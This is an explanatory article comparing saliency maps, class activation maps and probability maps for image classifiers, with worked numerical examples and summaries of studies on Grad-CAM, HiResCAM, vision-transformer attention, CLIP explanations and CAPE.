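# Saliency Maps, Class Activation Maps and Probability Maps: What Each Shows About an Image Classifier's Decision

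## What an image classifier computes, and two ways to draw it on the image

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as cat or dog, one type of lung tumour or another, or a painting by Rembrandt or by somebody else. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose constants (the weights) come from training on labelled examples. A trained network can be very accurate, but it gives its users only a category and a number. Researchers have therefore devised ways to draw part of the calculation on the picture, usually as a coloured overlay.

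These overlays are either saliency maps, which mark how strongly each pixel or region influenced the network's output, or probability maps, which colour each region by the class probability the network gives it. The two can look almost identical in print, and telling them apart requires a rough idea of what the network calculates.

### From pixels to class scores

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, from 0 for black to 255 for white in the common 8-bit format, and a colour image is three such grids, one each for red, green and blue (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A convolutional neural network, or CNN, runs small pattern detectors over these grids, each a block of weights covering, for example, three pixels by three. At every position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values they cover and adds up the products. The sum is large where the pixels match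 the pattern and small or negative where they don't. The sums from one detector form a grid called a feature map, which shows where in the image its pattern occurs and how strongly. (Fleuret, in *Convolutions*, calls it an activation map.) Training sets the weights, so nobody has written down what each detector is for.

The next layer runs its own detectors over those feature maps, and so on through many layers, so later detectors respond to combinations of simpler patterns. The maps also shrink along the way. In one experiment in *CAPE* (Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the network reduced a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to maps of 7 by 7 cells, each representing a square 32 pixels wide. Any overlay drawn from the last layer is therefore coarse. The part of the input that influences a cell, its receptive field, is usually larger than the square that cell represents.

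In a common design, the network averages each of its last feature maps into a single number, then computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class, using a separate set of weights per class. This sum is the class score, or logit. The pattern a map detects counts for or against the class depending on whether the map's weight is positive or negative. The course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* describe the whole network as one differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores. "Differentiable" means that one can calculate how much a score would change if a pixel changed slightly, and several kinds of saliency map depend on this calculation.

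### Softmax and the threshold

A class score can be any number, positive or negative. To turn the scores into probabilities the network applies the softmax function, which raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total over all classes:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Here $s_c$ is the score of class *c*, and the sum runs over every class *k*. Suppose a cat-or-dog network computes a score of 2.0 for cat and 0.5 for dog. The exponentials are 7.39 and 1.65, which add up to 9.04. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives a probability of 0.82 for cat and 0.18 for dog. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probabilities, because with two classes only the difference between the scores matters, as the textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* shows.

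A decision also needs a threshold. With two classes the usual threshold is 0.5, where the two scores tie, so the example counts as a cat. Other thresholds are possible, and a clinic that fears a missed tumour more than a false alarm might choose a lower one. With many classes the network's answer is normally the class with the highest score, which may be well below 0.5. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* includes a photograph of a dog that a 1,000-class network labelled a greyhound with a probability of 35%.

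Softmax outputs are positive and add up to 1, but they may not match how often the labels are correct. Doubling both scores in the example, to 4.0 and 1.0, raises the probability of cat from 0.82 to 0.95. Doubling the scores for every picture would not change any predicted label. Training can inflate scores in this way because the quantity it minimises keeps falling as the scores move further apart, even after the label is correct. Probabilities are calibrated if they match frequencies, so about 80% of the labels given a probability of 0.8 should be correct. *Softmax Regression* treats calibration as something to test on pictures kept out of training.

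### Where the influence lies, and what the network concludes

A simple way to test which regions of an image influenced the classifier's answer is to cover them up. Zeiler and Fergus, as Bau Lab's *Salience Maps* describes, moved a small grey square across a picture, ran the network again for each position and plotted how far the score of the target class fell. In many cases the square made very little difference over most of the picture and a huge difference in a few places. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, instead uses calculus to map how sensitive the class score is to a small change in each pixel. Class activation maps (CAM) and their generalisation Grad-CAM, which work from the last feature maps, belong to the same family, as do pictures called sensitivity maps, pixel attribution maps and feature relevance.

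A probability map instead shows the answer the network gives for each region of the image. Frank and Frank (2020), in *Analysis of Dutch Master Paintings with Convolutional Neural Networks*, made such maps by cutting each painting into small squares, or tiles. They discarded most of the tiles, keeping only those with at least as much visual variety as the whole painting, and had the network classify each remaining tile on its own. The colour of a region shows the resulting probability, and grey marks regions the network never examined. To classify the whole painting, they averaged the probabilities of the remaining tiles and applied the threshold of 0.5.

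An invented example shows how far influence and conclusion can come apart. Take the cat-or-dog network and a photograph of a cat on a carpet, next to a dog's rubber bone. The cat score exceeds the dog score by 1.5, as before. Suppose that this difference is the sum of contributions from four parts of the photograph, and that covering a part removes its contribution and nothing else. (Real networks rarely divide up so neatly.)

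| Part of the photograph | Contribution to cat score minus dog score | Probability of cat with this part covered |
|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | +2.5 | 0.27 |
| Cat's body | +0.6 | 0.71 |
| Rubber bone | −1.7 | 0.96 |
| Carpet | +0.1 | 0.80 |

With nothing covered, the probability of cat is 0.82. The bone is the second most influential part of the photograph, and it lowers that probability. A map that shows only the size of each influence will colour the bone brightly, and a reader who takes bright to mean "evidence of cat" will misread it. Grad-CAM avoids this error. As *Saliency Maps* explains, it sets negative values to zero before display, because the viewer is assumed to want only what contributes to the chosen class. The bone would then disappear from the map for cat, although covering it changes the probability more than covering the cat's whole body does.

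Probability maps can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a second network cuts the same photograph into 100 tiles, classifies each one and averages the results, and the average is again 0.82. One tile, which contains the tip of the cat's tail, gets a probability of 0.95, so it will be among the reddest on the map. Yet removing it would only lower the average to 0.819, which means the tile has almost no effect on the result even though the network is confident about it.

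A region's class probability can differ even more from its contribution to the decision when regions have unequal weights. In a classifier built by Chowdhury and colleagues, each region adds its class probability multiplied by its weight to the final probability. A region with a probability of 0.95 and a weight of 0.01 therefore adds less than 0.01, while a region with a probability of 0.60 and a weight of 0.40 adds 0.24. A map of the probabilities alone does not show this difference. Frank (2020) states in *Resource-Frugal Classification and Analysis of Pathology Slides Using Image Entropy* that his probability maps of tumour slides do not rank regions by their importance to the classification.

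### Why the two pictures are easy to confuse

Both kinds of map commonly appear as a transparent colour overlay on the original image, ranging from red to blue. In Frank and Frank's probability maps, red marks a probability of at least 0.65 that Rembrandt painted the region, and blue marks a probability of 0.35 or less, which is a fairly strong indication that he did not. In a saliency map with the usual colours, red marks a large influence and blue marks little or none, so a blue region there is not evidence against Rembrandt.

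The values on a saliency map can also be mistaken for probabilities. Software normally rescales each map for display, setting its lowest value to 0 and its highest to 1. Chowdhury and colleagues write this range for class activation maps as 0 to 100%, which looks like a range of probabilities. But a region marked 100% is only the most influential region for that class in that picture. Nearly every map has such a region, including the map for a class to which the network assigns a probability near zero. Because each map is rescaled separately, one cannot compare colours between maps for different classes.

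### Two senses of "attention"

The word "attention" adds to the confusion. People loosely say that a network "pays attention to" or "looks at" the regions that most influence its output, and Frank and Frank describe Grad-CAM heat maps in these terms. These phrases are metaphors, since a CNN applies the same arithmetic to the pixels inside and outside the bright patch.

In its technical sense, attention is a component of some networks, and it is central to transformers, a newer family of networks. The component computes a number, called an attention weight, for each part of the image or each tile, then multiplies that part's features by its weight and adds up the results. The weights set how much each part counts in the network's combined representation of the image. The network computes them as part of its own calculation, whereas a Grad-CAM heat map comes from a separate calculation done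 afterwards. A plain CNN has no attention weights, but people still publish "attention maps" of it. Chowdhury and colleagues use "attention" in both senses within a few paragraphs, first for heat maps in general and then for the mechanism in transformers.

A tile with a large attention weight may count for the class or against it, much as the rubber bone had a large influence but counted against cat.

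### Which feature, and would changing it change the answer?

Suppose a saliency map marks the cat's face, and a probability map gives the face 0.97. The maps show which region influenced the network and how the network classifies that region. A third question is which feature of the face the network used, and whether changing that feature would change its answer. The feature could be the ears, the whiskers, the colour or texture of the fur, or some regularity in the pixels that no person would notice. All of these occupy the same patch, so covering it with a grey square removes them all at once. To find out which one the network used, someone has to alter one feature and keep the others the same, for example by recolouring the fur without changing the outline.

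*Saliency Maps* gives the example of a network that correctly labelled a photograph of ramen "soup bowl", with a probability of 50%. SmoothGrad, which averages sensitivity maps over many noisy copies of the picture, marked some of the ingredients, such as the eggs and the meat, and the area around the chopsticks. Grad-CAM marked the egg and the upper part of the bowl. The network may have relied on the eggs and chopsticks together, or on the shape of the bowl together with some of its contents. The chapter concludes "We just do not know" and attributes this to the lack of a known correct explanation to check a map against.

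Frank makes a similar complaint about Grad-CAM, that it identifies the pixels on which a classification depended most strongly, whatever the basis of the classification. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to his probability maps. A red region on a tumour slide marks where the network gave a strong answer, without showing the reason for it. Frank expects clinicians to use the map to judge whether the network relied on the proper anatomy. That can work when a pathologist who is shown the right region already knows what to look for in it.

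Saliency maps usually leave out general properties of an image, because these do not belong to particular pixels. The user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that the maps led participants to notice the highlighted features and to suggest that those features were important for the classification. The paper also raises the possibility that viewers give general properties too little weight, even where the network depends on them.

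When a map shows a bright patch over a cat's face, most viewers think of ears and whiskers without noticing that they supplied these details themselves, though they may be right. Portraits by a master and portraits by his pupil are subtle categories, meaning that a viewer cannot readily point to the difference or name it. Someone who sees a painted hand marked in red or blue still cannot tell which property of the paint produced the colour.

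## A cat and a dog in one photograph: class activation maps

*Grad-CAM*, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, demonstrates its method on a photograph of a boxer dog and a striped cat. The CNN used, VGG-16, has a category for each animal. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" marks only the cat, and the map for "boxer" marks only the dog. Guided Backpropagation, an older method that works on single pixels, produces almost the same picture for both categories. The two methods differ mainly in where in the network the map is computed.

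### From pixel gradients to class activation maps

Gradient saliency, the method of *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, works on the pixels themselves. It starts from an imaginary classifier whose class score is a weighted sum of pixel values:

$$S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$$

Here $I$ is the picture written as one long list of numbers, $w_c$ holds a weight for each of them, and $b_c$ is a constant. In such a classifier the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance for class *c*. The score of a real CNN is far more complicated, but for pictures very similar to a given one, $I_0$, a weighted sum approximates it, much as a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. The weights of the approximation are the derivatives of the score:

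$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients used in training, computes all these derivatives in one backward pass. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and the saliency map shows the largest absolute value of the three.

Because the map omits the sign of each derivative, a bright pixel may count for the class or against it. A derivative also describes only the effect of small changes. *Saliency Maps* illustrates this with a unit whose output levels off at 1. Past that point the unit's gradient is zero, so its inputs appear unimportant on the map even if the score depends heavily on them.

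The maps tend to fall on objects. Simonyan and his co-authors used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest, with an error rate of 46.4% when allowed five guesses per picture. The winner's error rate was 29.9%, but the winner had trained on the positions of objects as well as their names. When a photograph contains two objects, a map also needs to show which one supports a given class, but Selvaraju and colleagues report that pixel-level maps for different classes in the same photograph are nearly identical.

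Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, work on the last feature maps instead. Their class activation map, or CAM, requires the common design in which each class score is a weighted sum of averaged feature maps. They add up the cells of a map instead of averaging them, which changes only the scale, and they set the constant term to zero. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map *k* in row *i* and column *j*, and $w_k^c$ the weight of that map for class *c*. The class activation map gives each cell the value

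$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

This is the amount that the cell adds to the class score $S_c$. The network adds up each feature map first and applies the weights afterwards, but the order of addition makes no difference, so the values of the whole map add up exactly to the score:

$$\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij} = S_c$$

Each class has its own weights, so each has its own map. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" marks the round upper part, while the map for "palace" marks the flat lower part.

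Few networks of the time had the required form. Zhou and colleagues replaced the last layers of three well-known CNNs with pooling and a single weighted sum, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. In the same kind of box-drawing test on ImageNet's validation pictures, the maps from the rebuilt GoogLeNet had an error of 43.0%, compared with 50.6% for gradient saliency on the original GoogLeNet.

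Grad-CAM avoids the rebuilding. It replaces the learned weight of each feature map with the average gradient of the class score over that map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $y^c$ is the class score, written $S_c$ above, and $Z$ is the number of cells. ReLU (rectified linear unit) sets negative values to zero. Since almost any CNN has gradients at its last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM works even on networks with several more layers between the feature maps and the output. On a network that has the form CAM requires, the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map and proportional to $w_k^c$, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, apart from the scale and the negative values. Consistent with this, Selvaraju and colleagues report the same localisation error for both methods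 on GoogLeNet, 49.34% with five guesses.

### A worked example with four cells

In a small example network, the last layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. One map responds to pointed ears and the other to muzzles. For a photograph with a cat at top left and a dog at bottom right, the ear map has the value 4 at top left, the muzzle map has the value 3 at bottom right, and all other values are zero. The cat score gives the ear map a weight of 1 and the muzzle map a weight of −0.5. The dog score gives the ear map a weight of −0.5 and the muzzle map a weight of 1.

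The top left cell of the cat map is 1 × 4 = 4, and the bottom right cell is −0.5 × 3 = −1.5. They add up to a cat score of 2.5. The same cells of the dog map are −2 and 3, which gives a dog score of 1. The scores differ by 1.5, so softmax gives a probability of 0.82 for cat.

Softmax can also turn each cell's two values into a probability of cat, ignoring the other three cells. The top-left values, 4 and −2, give 0.998, and the bottom-right values, −1.5 and 3, give 0.011.

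| Cell | Cat map | Dog map | Cat map as displayed | Dog map as displayed | Probability of cat from this cell alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (ear) | 4 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0.998 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right (muzzle) | −1.5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.011 |

The last column is a small probability map. It compares the two animals in one picture, with the empty cells in between at 0.5, whereas a class activation map covers one class at a time. But it is a poor guide to how much each cell contributes to a score. If the ear detector fired 8 instead of 4, the cell's contribution to the cat score would double, but its probability would rise only slightly, from 0.998 towards 1. The cell probabilities, whose mean is 0.50, also don't average to the network's final probability, because this network adds up scores first and applies softmax once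 at the end. Frank and Frank's procedure for paintings instead applies softmax to each tile and then averages the results.

The two columns "as displayed" show the maps after ReLU and after rescaling to a maximum of 1. ReLU changed the dog's muzzle from −1.5 to 0, so in the cat map it looks the same as an empty corner, although it lowered the cat score by more than a third of what the ear added. Selvaraju and colleagues defend this step by arguing that negative cells probably belong to other categories, and they found that maps without it sometimes spread beyond the chosen class. They also show that the lost part can be recovered by reversing the sign of the gradients before the ReLU, which gives a map of whatever counts against the class. Here that map would be 0, 0, 0 and 1.5. Removing the muzzle would raise the probability of cat from 0.82 to 0.998.

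Rescaling discards the strength of the evidence. Suppose the ear is half hidden and the detector outputs only 0.4. The cat score falls to −1.1, the dog score rises to 2.8, and the probability of cat drops to 0.02, but the displayed cat map is still 1, 0, 0, 0.

### What the photograph and its viewers showed

Something similar happened with the real photograph, to which VGG-16 originally gave a probability of 0.4 for boxer and 0.2 for tiger cat. Selvaraju and colleagues altered the pixels imperceptibly so that the network labelled the picture "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of boxer fell to about $10^{-20}$ and that of tiger cat to less than $10^{-16}$, but the Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the right animals. Selvaraju and colleagues count this as robustness, which is reasonable if the purpose is to find the cat. For someone who wants to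 know why the network answered as it did, it is a warning, because the map can mark the cat neatly even when the network gives "tiger cat" almost no probability.

The same paper compared its maps with occlusion, the grey-square test of Zeiler and Fergus. For the cat and the dog, the two methods picked out very similar regions. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, where 1 means the regions are ranked in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Even Grad-CAM's agreement with occlusion is therefore weak, and it is closer for the cat-and-dog photograph than for the average picture.

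Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people could tell the class from the map. They chose photographs that contained exactly two labelled categories and used four methods to make maps for 90 combinations of photograph and category. They then asked 43 online workers which of the two categories each map depicted, with nine answers per map. The workers were right 44.44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation and 61.23% with Guided Grad-CAM. If they had only the two categories to choose from, guessing would give about 50%, so the better result is modest. The study left out plain Grad-CAM, the coarse heat map that Guided Grad-CAM multiplies by the fine detail of Guided Backpropagation. Plain Grad-CAM later passed a test with scrambled weights that Guided Grad-CAM failed.

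In a second study, 54 workers compared two networks, the more accurate VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, using only maps for pictures that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour VGG-16, the average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. The workers could pick out the better network, and they did so nearly as well with Guided Backpropagation, even though they could not tell its maps apart by class.

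### Doctors and nurses

The paper's most useful experiment concerns a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the category. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each word from an image search engine. The network did well on validation pictures from the same search, but its accuracy was 82% on a test set with men and women balanced in both professions.

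The network labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors, and Grad-CAM maps marked faces and hairstyles. The researchers then counted the people in the search results and found men in 78% of the pictures of doctors and women in 93% of those of nurses. They added pictures of male nurses and female doctors to the training set, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy on the balanced test rose to 90%, and the new maps marked white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

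The map of a face gave the researchers the idea that gender was the problem, but it could not establish this by itself, since a face has many other properties. They checked the idea by counting and by changing the data, and both checks supported it. The idea was easy to form because anyone can see whether the person in a photograph is likely to be a man or a woman.

### Different places and familiar differences

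The cat and the dog are an easy case for the method for two reasons. They occupy different parts of the photograph, so dividing the class score by location also divides it by animal, and a 14 by 14 grid is fine enough to do this. The viewer also knows what cats and dogs look like, and can fill in the rest of the explanation after seeing a patch over the muzzle. The map is much less informative when the viewer lacks that knowledge. Selvaraju and colleagues admit that the coarse heat map does not make clear why the network chose "tiger cat" and not some other cat. With look-alike classes such as husky and malamute, location also stops separating the classes, because the evidence for both lies on the same animal.

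Grad-CAM can go wrong even on an easy picture. *Saliency Maps* includes a photograph of a dog beside a copy of the book that contains the chapter. VGG-16 labelled the photograph a greyhound. The dog is easy to recognise and occupies a separate part of the picture, but Grad-CAM marks only the area around the book.

Paintings of saints meet both conditions, because Christian artists gave each saint a set of emblems. Jerome holds a stone and appears with a lion and a cardinal's hat, and Sebastian appears with arrows. In *Comparing CAM Algorithms for the Identification of Salient Image Features* (2021), Pinciroli Vago, Milani and colleagues studied a CNN trained on ArtDL, a collection of 42,479 images of artworks with ten saints as its classes. They drew 2,957 boxes around emblems and other identifying features in 823 of these images, and compared the boxes with maps from CAM, Grad-CAM and two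 later variants.

They measured agreement by intersection over union, the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Boxes drawn automatically from Grad-CAM around the whole saint had an average overlap of 55% with boxes drawn by hand, and about 61% of them exceeded the usual 50% threshold. The automatic boxes scored 31% on mean average precision, a standard measure for object detectors, although nobody had trained the network to locate objects. These figures may overstate how well the method works, because the procedure for drawing the boxes kept only images on which all four kinds of map already met a minimum overlap.

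The maps marked an hourglass in a painting of Jerome and a bird in one of John the Baptist. These looked like errors because neither object was on the annotators' list, but both turned out to be rarer emblems of the saints. In a Baptism of Christ, the map for John also covered Christ, a mistake that anyone who knows the story can spot at once. The error arose because the training pictures so often show the two men together.

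### Regions the network did not use

A bright cell in a CAM map is, by construction, one that raised the class score. Grad-CAM averages the gradients, so it can also brighten cells that did not raise the score, as Draelos and Carin (2020) pointed out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*.

The four-cell network can show how this happens if we replace the pooling of the ear map with a separate weight for each cell, 1 at top left and 0 in the other three. The ear detector outputs 4 at top left, on the cat's ear, and 4 at bottom left, on the pointed corner of a cushion. The cushion adds nothing to the cat score because its weight is 0. But Grad-CAM averages the four weights to 0.25 and multiplies the whole feature map by that number, so the ear and the cushion both get a value of 1 and look equally bright.

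HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin propose, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and only then adds up the feature maps:

$$\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication cell by cell. In the example, the ear gets 4 and the cushion 0. Draelos and Carin prove that for any CNN with a single fully connected layer (one weighted sum per class) after its last feature maps, HiResCAM shows exactly what each cell contributed to the score. The proof covers cells of those feature maps, and a cell may depend on pixels well outside the square it represents.

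How much the objection matters depends on the network. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets end in average pooling and one fully connected layer, and on these networks CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree. Pinciroli Vago and colleagues found CAM clearly worse than Grad-CAM on a ResNet, though probably because of how they computed or processed the maps. VGG-16 has several layers after its feature maps, so neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has a guarantee there. The main cat and dog maps, the doctor and nurse maps and the map of the greyhound's book all come from VGG-16. The cat and dog maps at least have supporting evidence, since occlusion gave similar regions and Selvaraju and colleagues repeated the maps on a ResNet.

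People tend to prefer Grad-CAM maps to HiResCAM maps, although Grad-CAM's are less faithful. Draelos and Carin showed online workers 250 pairs of maps from a modified ResNet without pooling, a network on which the two methods give different maps. They asked three questions about each pair and collected five answers to each question. For pictures of dogs, workers called the Grad-CAM map more focused on the dog in 53% of answers and the HiResCAM map in 26%. For cats, the figures were 49% and 25%. Grad-CAM's averaging tends to spread a map into larger, rounder patches that cover more of the animal.

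Draelos and Carin therefore reject overlap with the object as a test of an explanation. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a faithful map should mark the tracks, so it will score badly against an outline of the train. Overlap can still reveal something about the network if the map is known to be faithful. The 55% for the saints came from a ResNet of the right form for a faithful map, so by this reasoning it is mainly evidence that the network relied on the figures of the saints.

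### Attention maps inside vision transformers

Many newer image classifiers are transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the picture into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and in each layer computes attention weights between every pair of patches. It also processes one extra item, the classification token, and computes the class scores from that token alone. The attention weights between the token and the patches form a grid that can be laid over the picture, and researchers have often published this grid as an explanation.

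Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, object that such a map cannot be specific to a class. The same is true of rollout, a method that combines the attention of all the layers. It averages the attention grids $A^{(b)}$ of layer *b* over their parallel copies, called heads, adds the identity matrix $I$ to account for information that bypasses the attention, and multiplies the results:

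$$\text{rollout} = \prod_b \left(I + \mathbb{E}_h A^{(b)}\right)$$

This formula has no term for the class, so a photograph of a cat and a dog gets the same rollout map whether the viewer is interested in the cat or the dog.

Chefer and colleagues make the map depend on the class by working backwards from the class's score. For each attention weight, they compute the gradient, which measures how strongly the weight affects the score, and the relevance, which they find by passing the score back through the layers and dividing it up at each step. They replace $A^{(b)}$ with the product of the two, setting negative values to zero. To test the maps on ImageNet photographs, they masked pixels from the most relevant to the least and recorded how the network's accuracy fell, where a faster fall suggests a better map. They also compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects in the photographs.

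| Map | Depends on the class? | Average accuracy under masking, % (lower is better) | Pixels matching the outline, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | No | 23.99 | 67.84 |
| Rollout | No | 20.05 | 73.54 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to the ViT | Yes | 34.06 | 64.44 |
| Chefer and colleagues | Yes | 17.03 | 79.70 |

Grad-CAM was the only older method to give visibly different maps for two objects in one photograph, but the maps were unconvincing. It also scored worst of the four methods in the table on both tests. Draelos and Carin's objection applies to the outline test. The masking test comes closer to measuring what the network used, but half-masked pictures are unlike anything in the training data, and the network may fail on them for that reason alone. Neither test shows that raw attention explains why the network answered "cat", and the survey *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026)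 still treats whether attention can serve as an explanation as an open research question.

### Maps for models that take words

A vision-language model handles pictures and text together. CLIP, a widely used one, has no fixed list of categories. The user types a word, and the score measures how similar the picture and the word are in the model's internal representation. This similarity is not a plain sum over cells, so the CAM identity no longer holds. Digital art collections now routinely use CLIP for searching. In *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, Schneider (2026) tested seven kinds of map on CLIP, using the saints of ArtDL and a second collection, IconArt.

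For each object, Schneider drew a box around the largest bright region and counted the object as found if the overlap with the annotated box was at least 30%. CLIP Surgery, which changes how the model computes attention while it runs, found 52.3% of the objects in ArtDL. LeGrad, a gradient method applied to a transformer version of CLIP, found 43.8%, and Grad-CAM found 26.8%. On IconArt, where nearly half of the objects take up less than 1% of the picture, the figures were 28.8%, 27.2% and 13.9%. LeGrad ran on a different network from the other six methods, so comparing it with CLIP Surgery is not quite fair, but Grad-CAM scored too far below both for such details to matter much.

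Schneider also asked 33 people, most of them with a basic knowledge of art history, to mark the region of a painting that corresponded to a word, and then to rank the seven maps by how well they matched. For the snake in Franz von Stuck's *Adam and Eve*, participants largely agreed on the ranking, with a Kendall's W of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. For "lustful", applied to a portrait of a musician, participants disagreed and no method came out ahead. The study measures whether a map matches people's expectations, not whether it is faithful. It does support the second of the two conditions, because people can judge a map of a snake, which has a location and a familiar shape, but have no agreed place to look for lust.

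The maps for "thief" were incoherent in a Calvary painting by Antonello da Messina. Two methods weakly marked both crucified thieves, and LeGrad marked only the feet of one. Schneider concludes that CLIP has probably not learned this sense of the word, in which case no method could have produced a good map.

Grad-CAM remains common in practice and as a baseline, even where newer methods perform better. For CLIP, the results support using CLIP Surgery, which needs only one modified run of the model and no gradients. ScoreCAM, whose maps participants also ranked highly, masks the picture with each feature map in turn and needs 3,072 runs per map on the same network. All of these methods require access to the model's internals, which companies that sell the largest current models do not usually give their customers. Without that access, users can still cover parts of the picture with a grey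 square and compare the model's answers, which takes one run for each position of the square.

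## Husky or malamute: class activation maps when the categories look alike

Even very different classes can have nearly identical saliency maps. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two saliency maps of one husky photograph that look essentially the same, although one is for the class "Siberian husky" and the other is for "transverse flute".

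Rudin explains this by noting that saliency maps tend to highlight edges, which stay in the same place whichever class the map is for. She also objects to the usual practice of publishing only the map for the correct class. A reader who sees the dog marked under "Siberian husky" will trust both the map and the network, without knowing that the map for a flute looks just as good. Even a network that was always wrong could produce such maps.

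Rescaling each map separately can have a similar effect. But the maps for the husky and the Alaskan malamute are similar even before rescaling, because the breeds share most of their features and a detector for pricked ears or thick fur raises both scores.

### An example with three cells

Suppose that a network has only these two classes and divides the photograph into three cells: face, fur and background.

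| Cell | Husky map | Malamute map | Husky map as displayed | Malamute map as displayed | Husky minus malamute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 5 | 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fur | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.6 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class score | 8 | 6.9 | | | 1.1 |

The fur contributed more than the face to the husky prediction, but a viewer would credit the face because both maps peak there. The face is strong evidence for a husky, but it is almost equally strong evidence for a malamute, and softmax depends only on the difference between the two scores. That difference is 1.1, which gives a probability of 0.75 for husky. The fur supplied 0.6 of it and the face 0.5. Covering the fur would lower the probability to 0.62, while covering the face would lower it to 0.65.

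The subtraction has to come before the rescaling. Subtracting the rescaled maps gives 0 for the face and 0.07 for the fur, which wrongly suggests that the face played no part.

Adding a third class with map values of 0.05, 0.03 and 0 to the same example can reproduce Rudin's flute. The class has a score of 0.08 and a probability of about 0.0003, but its displayed map is 1, 0.6 and 0, the same as the map for husky.

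On a network of the form that CAM requires, the difference between two class activation maps is itself a class activation map, with the difference between the two sets of weights in place of the weights for one class:

$$D_{ij} = \sum_k \left(w_k^{\text{husky}} - w_k^{\text{malamute}}\right) A^k_{ij}$$

The cells of this map add up to the difference between the two breeds' scores, apart from constant terms. A detector with the same weight for both breeds adds nothing to the map, however strongly it responds.

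*Finer-CAM* (2025) makes this kind of comparison a general method that works with several existing types of CAM. It compares the chosen class with similar classes and suppresses the features they share. Users can adjust the strength of the comparison. If the strength is the fraction of the rival's map that is subtracted, half strength in the example leaves 2.75 for the face and 1.8 for the fur, so the map still shows the whole dog, with the face brightest. At full strength, the fur is brightest.

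A difference map compares one class with another, so it may change if a different second class is chosen. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that fur texture may help tell a husky from a shih-tzu but is irrelevant to telling a dog from a cat. The paper argues that users often want such comparisons, for example what distinguishes this husky from other breeds, and that most saliency methods do not provide them.

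### CAPE: regions that add up to the probability

The values in a difference map are parts of a class score, so they do not tell a reader how many percentage points each region added to the probability. For an ordinary network there is no exact answer, because it adds up the cells first and applies softmax afterwards. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore change the classifier. Their method, CAPE, short for "CAM as a Probabilistic Ensemble", applies softmax twice and gives each cell the value

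$$\hat P_{ijc} = \frac{e^{M_{ijc}}}{\sum_{c'} e^{M_{ijc'}}} \cdot \frac{e^{\bar M_{ij}}}{\sum_{i'j'} e^{\bar M_{i'j'}}}$$

Here $M_{ijc}$ is the value of the class activation map for class *c* at row *i* and column *j*, including the constant term, and $\bar M_{ij}$ is the average of that value over all classes. The first fraction is the probability of class *c* based on this cell alone. The second is the cell's weight, and the weights of all cells sum to 1. The sum of $\hat P_{ijc}$ over all cells is the classifier's probability for class *c*, so subtracting the malamute map from the husky map gives each cell's difference in percentage points.

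Applying this formula to the three-cell example gives husky a probability of 0.62 instead of 0.75. The face now adds 22 points more to husky than to malamute, and the fur only 3 points more. This reverses their earlier order, because the large values on the face give that cell 88% of the weight. CAPE normally involves further training, which would change these numbers, but the example shows that CAPE is a different classifier and can give the same answer based on different parts of the image.

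For a real photograph of a husky, the original network gave husky 36.9% and malamute 14.7%. The two CAM maps marked similar regions, and subtracting one from the other gave values from −14 to +19 whose sum was not meaningful. The CAPE classifier gave husky 12.8% and malamute 10.9%, and its difference map divides this gap of 1.9 points among the regions. The strongest region favoured husky by 2.3 points, more than the whole gap, while two others favoured malamute by 1.9 and 1.8. Together, the five strongest regions on each side account for a net 1.1 points, or 58% of the gap. The difference map shows a close decision with large contributions on both sides, which neither CAM map showed.

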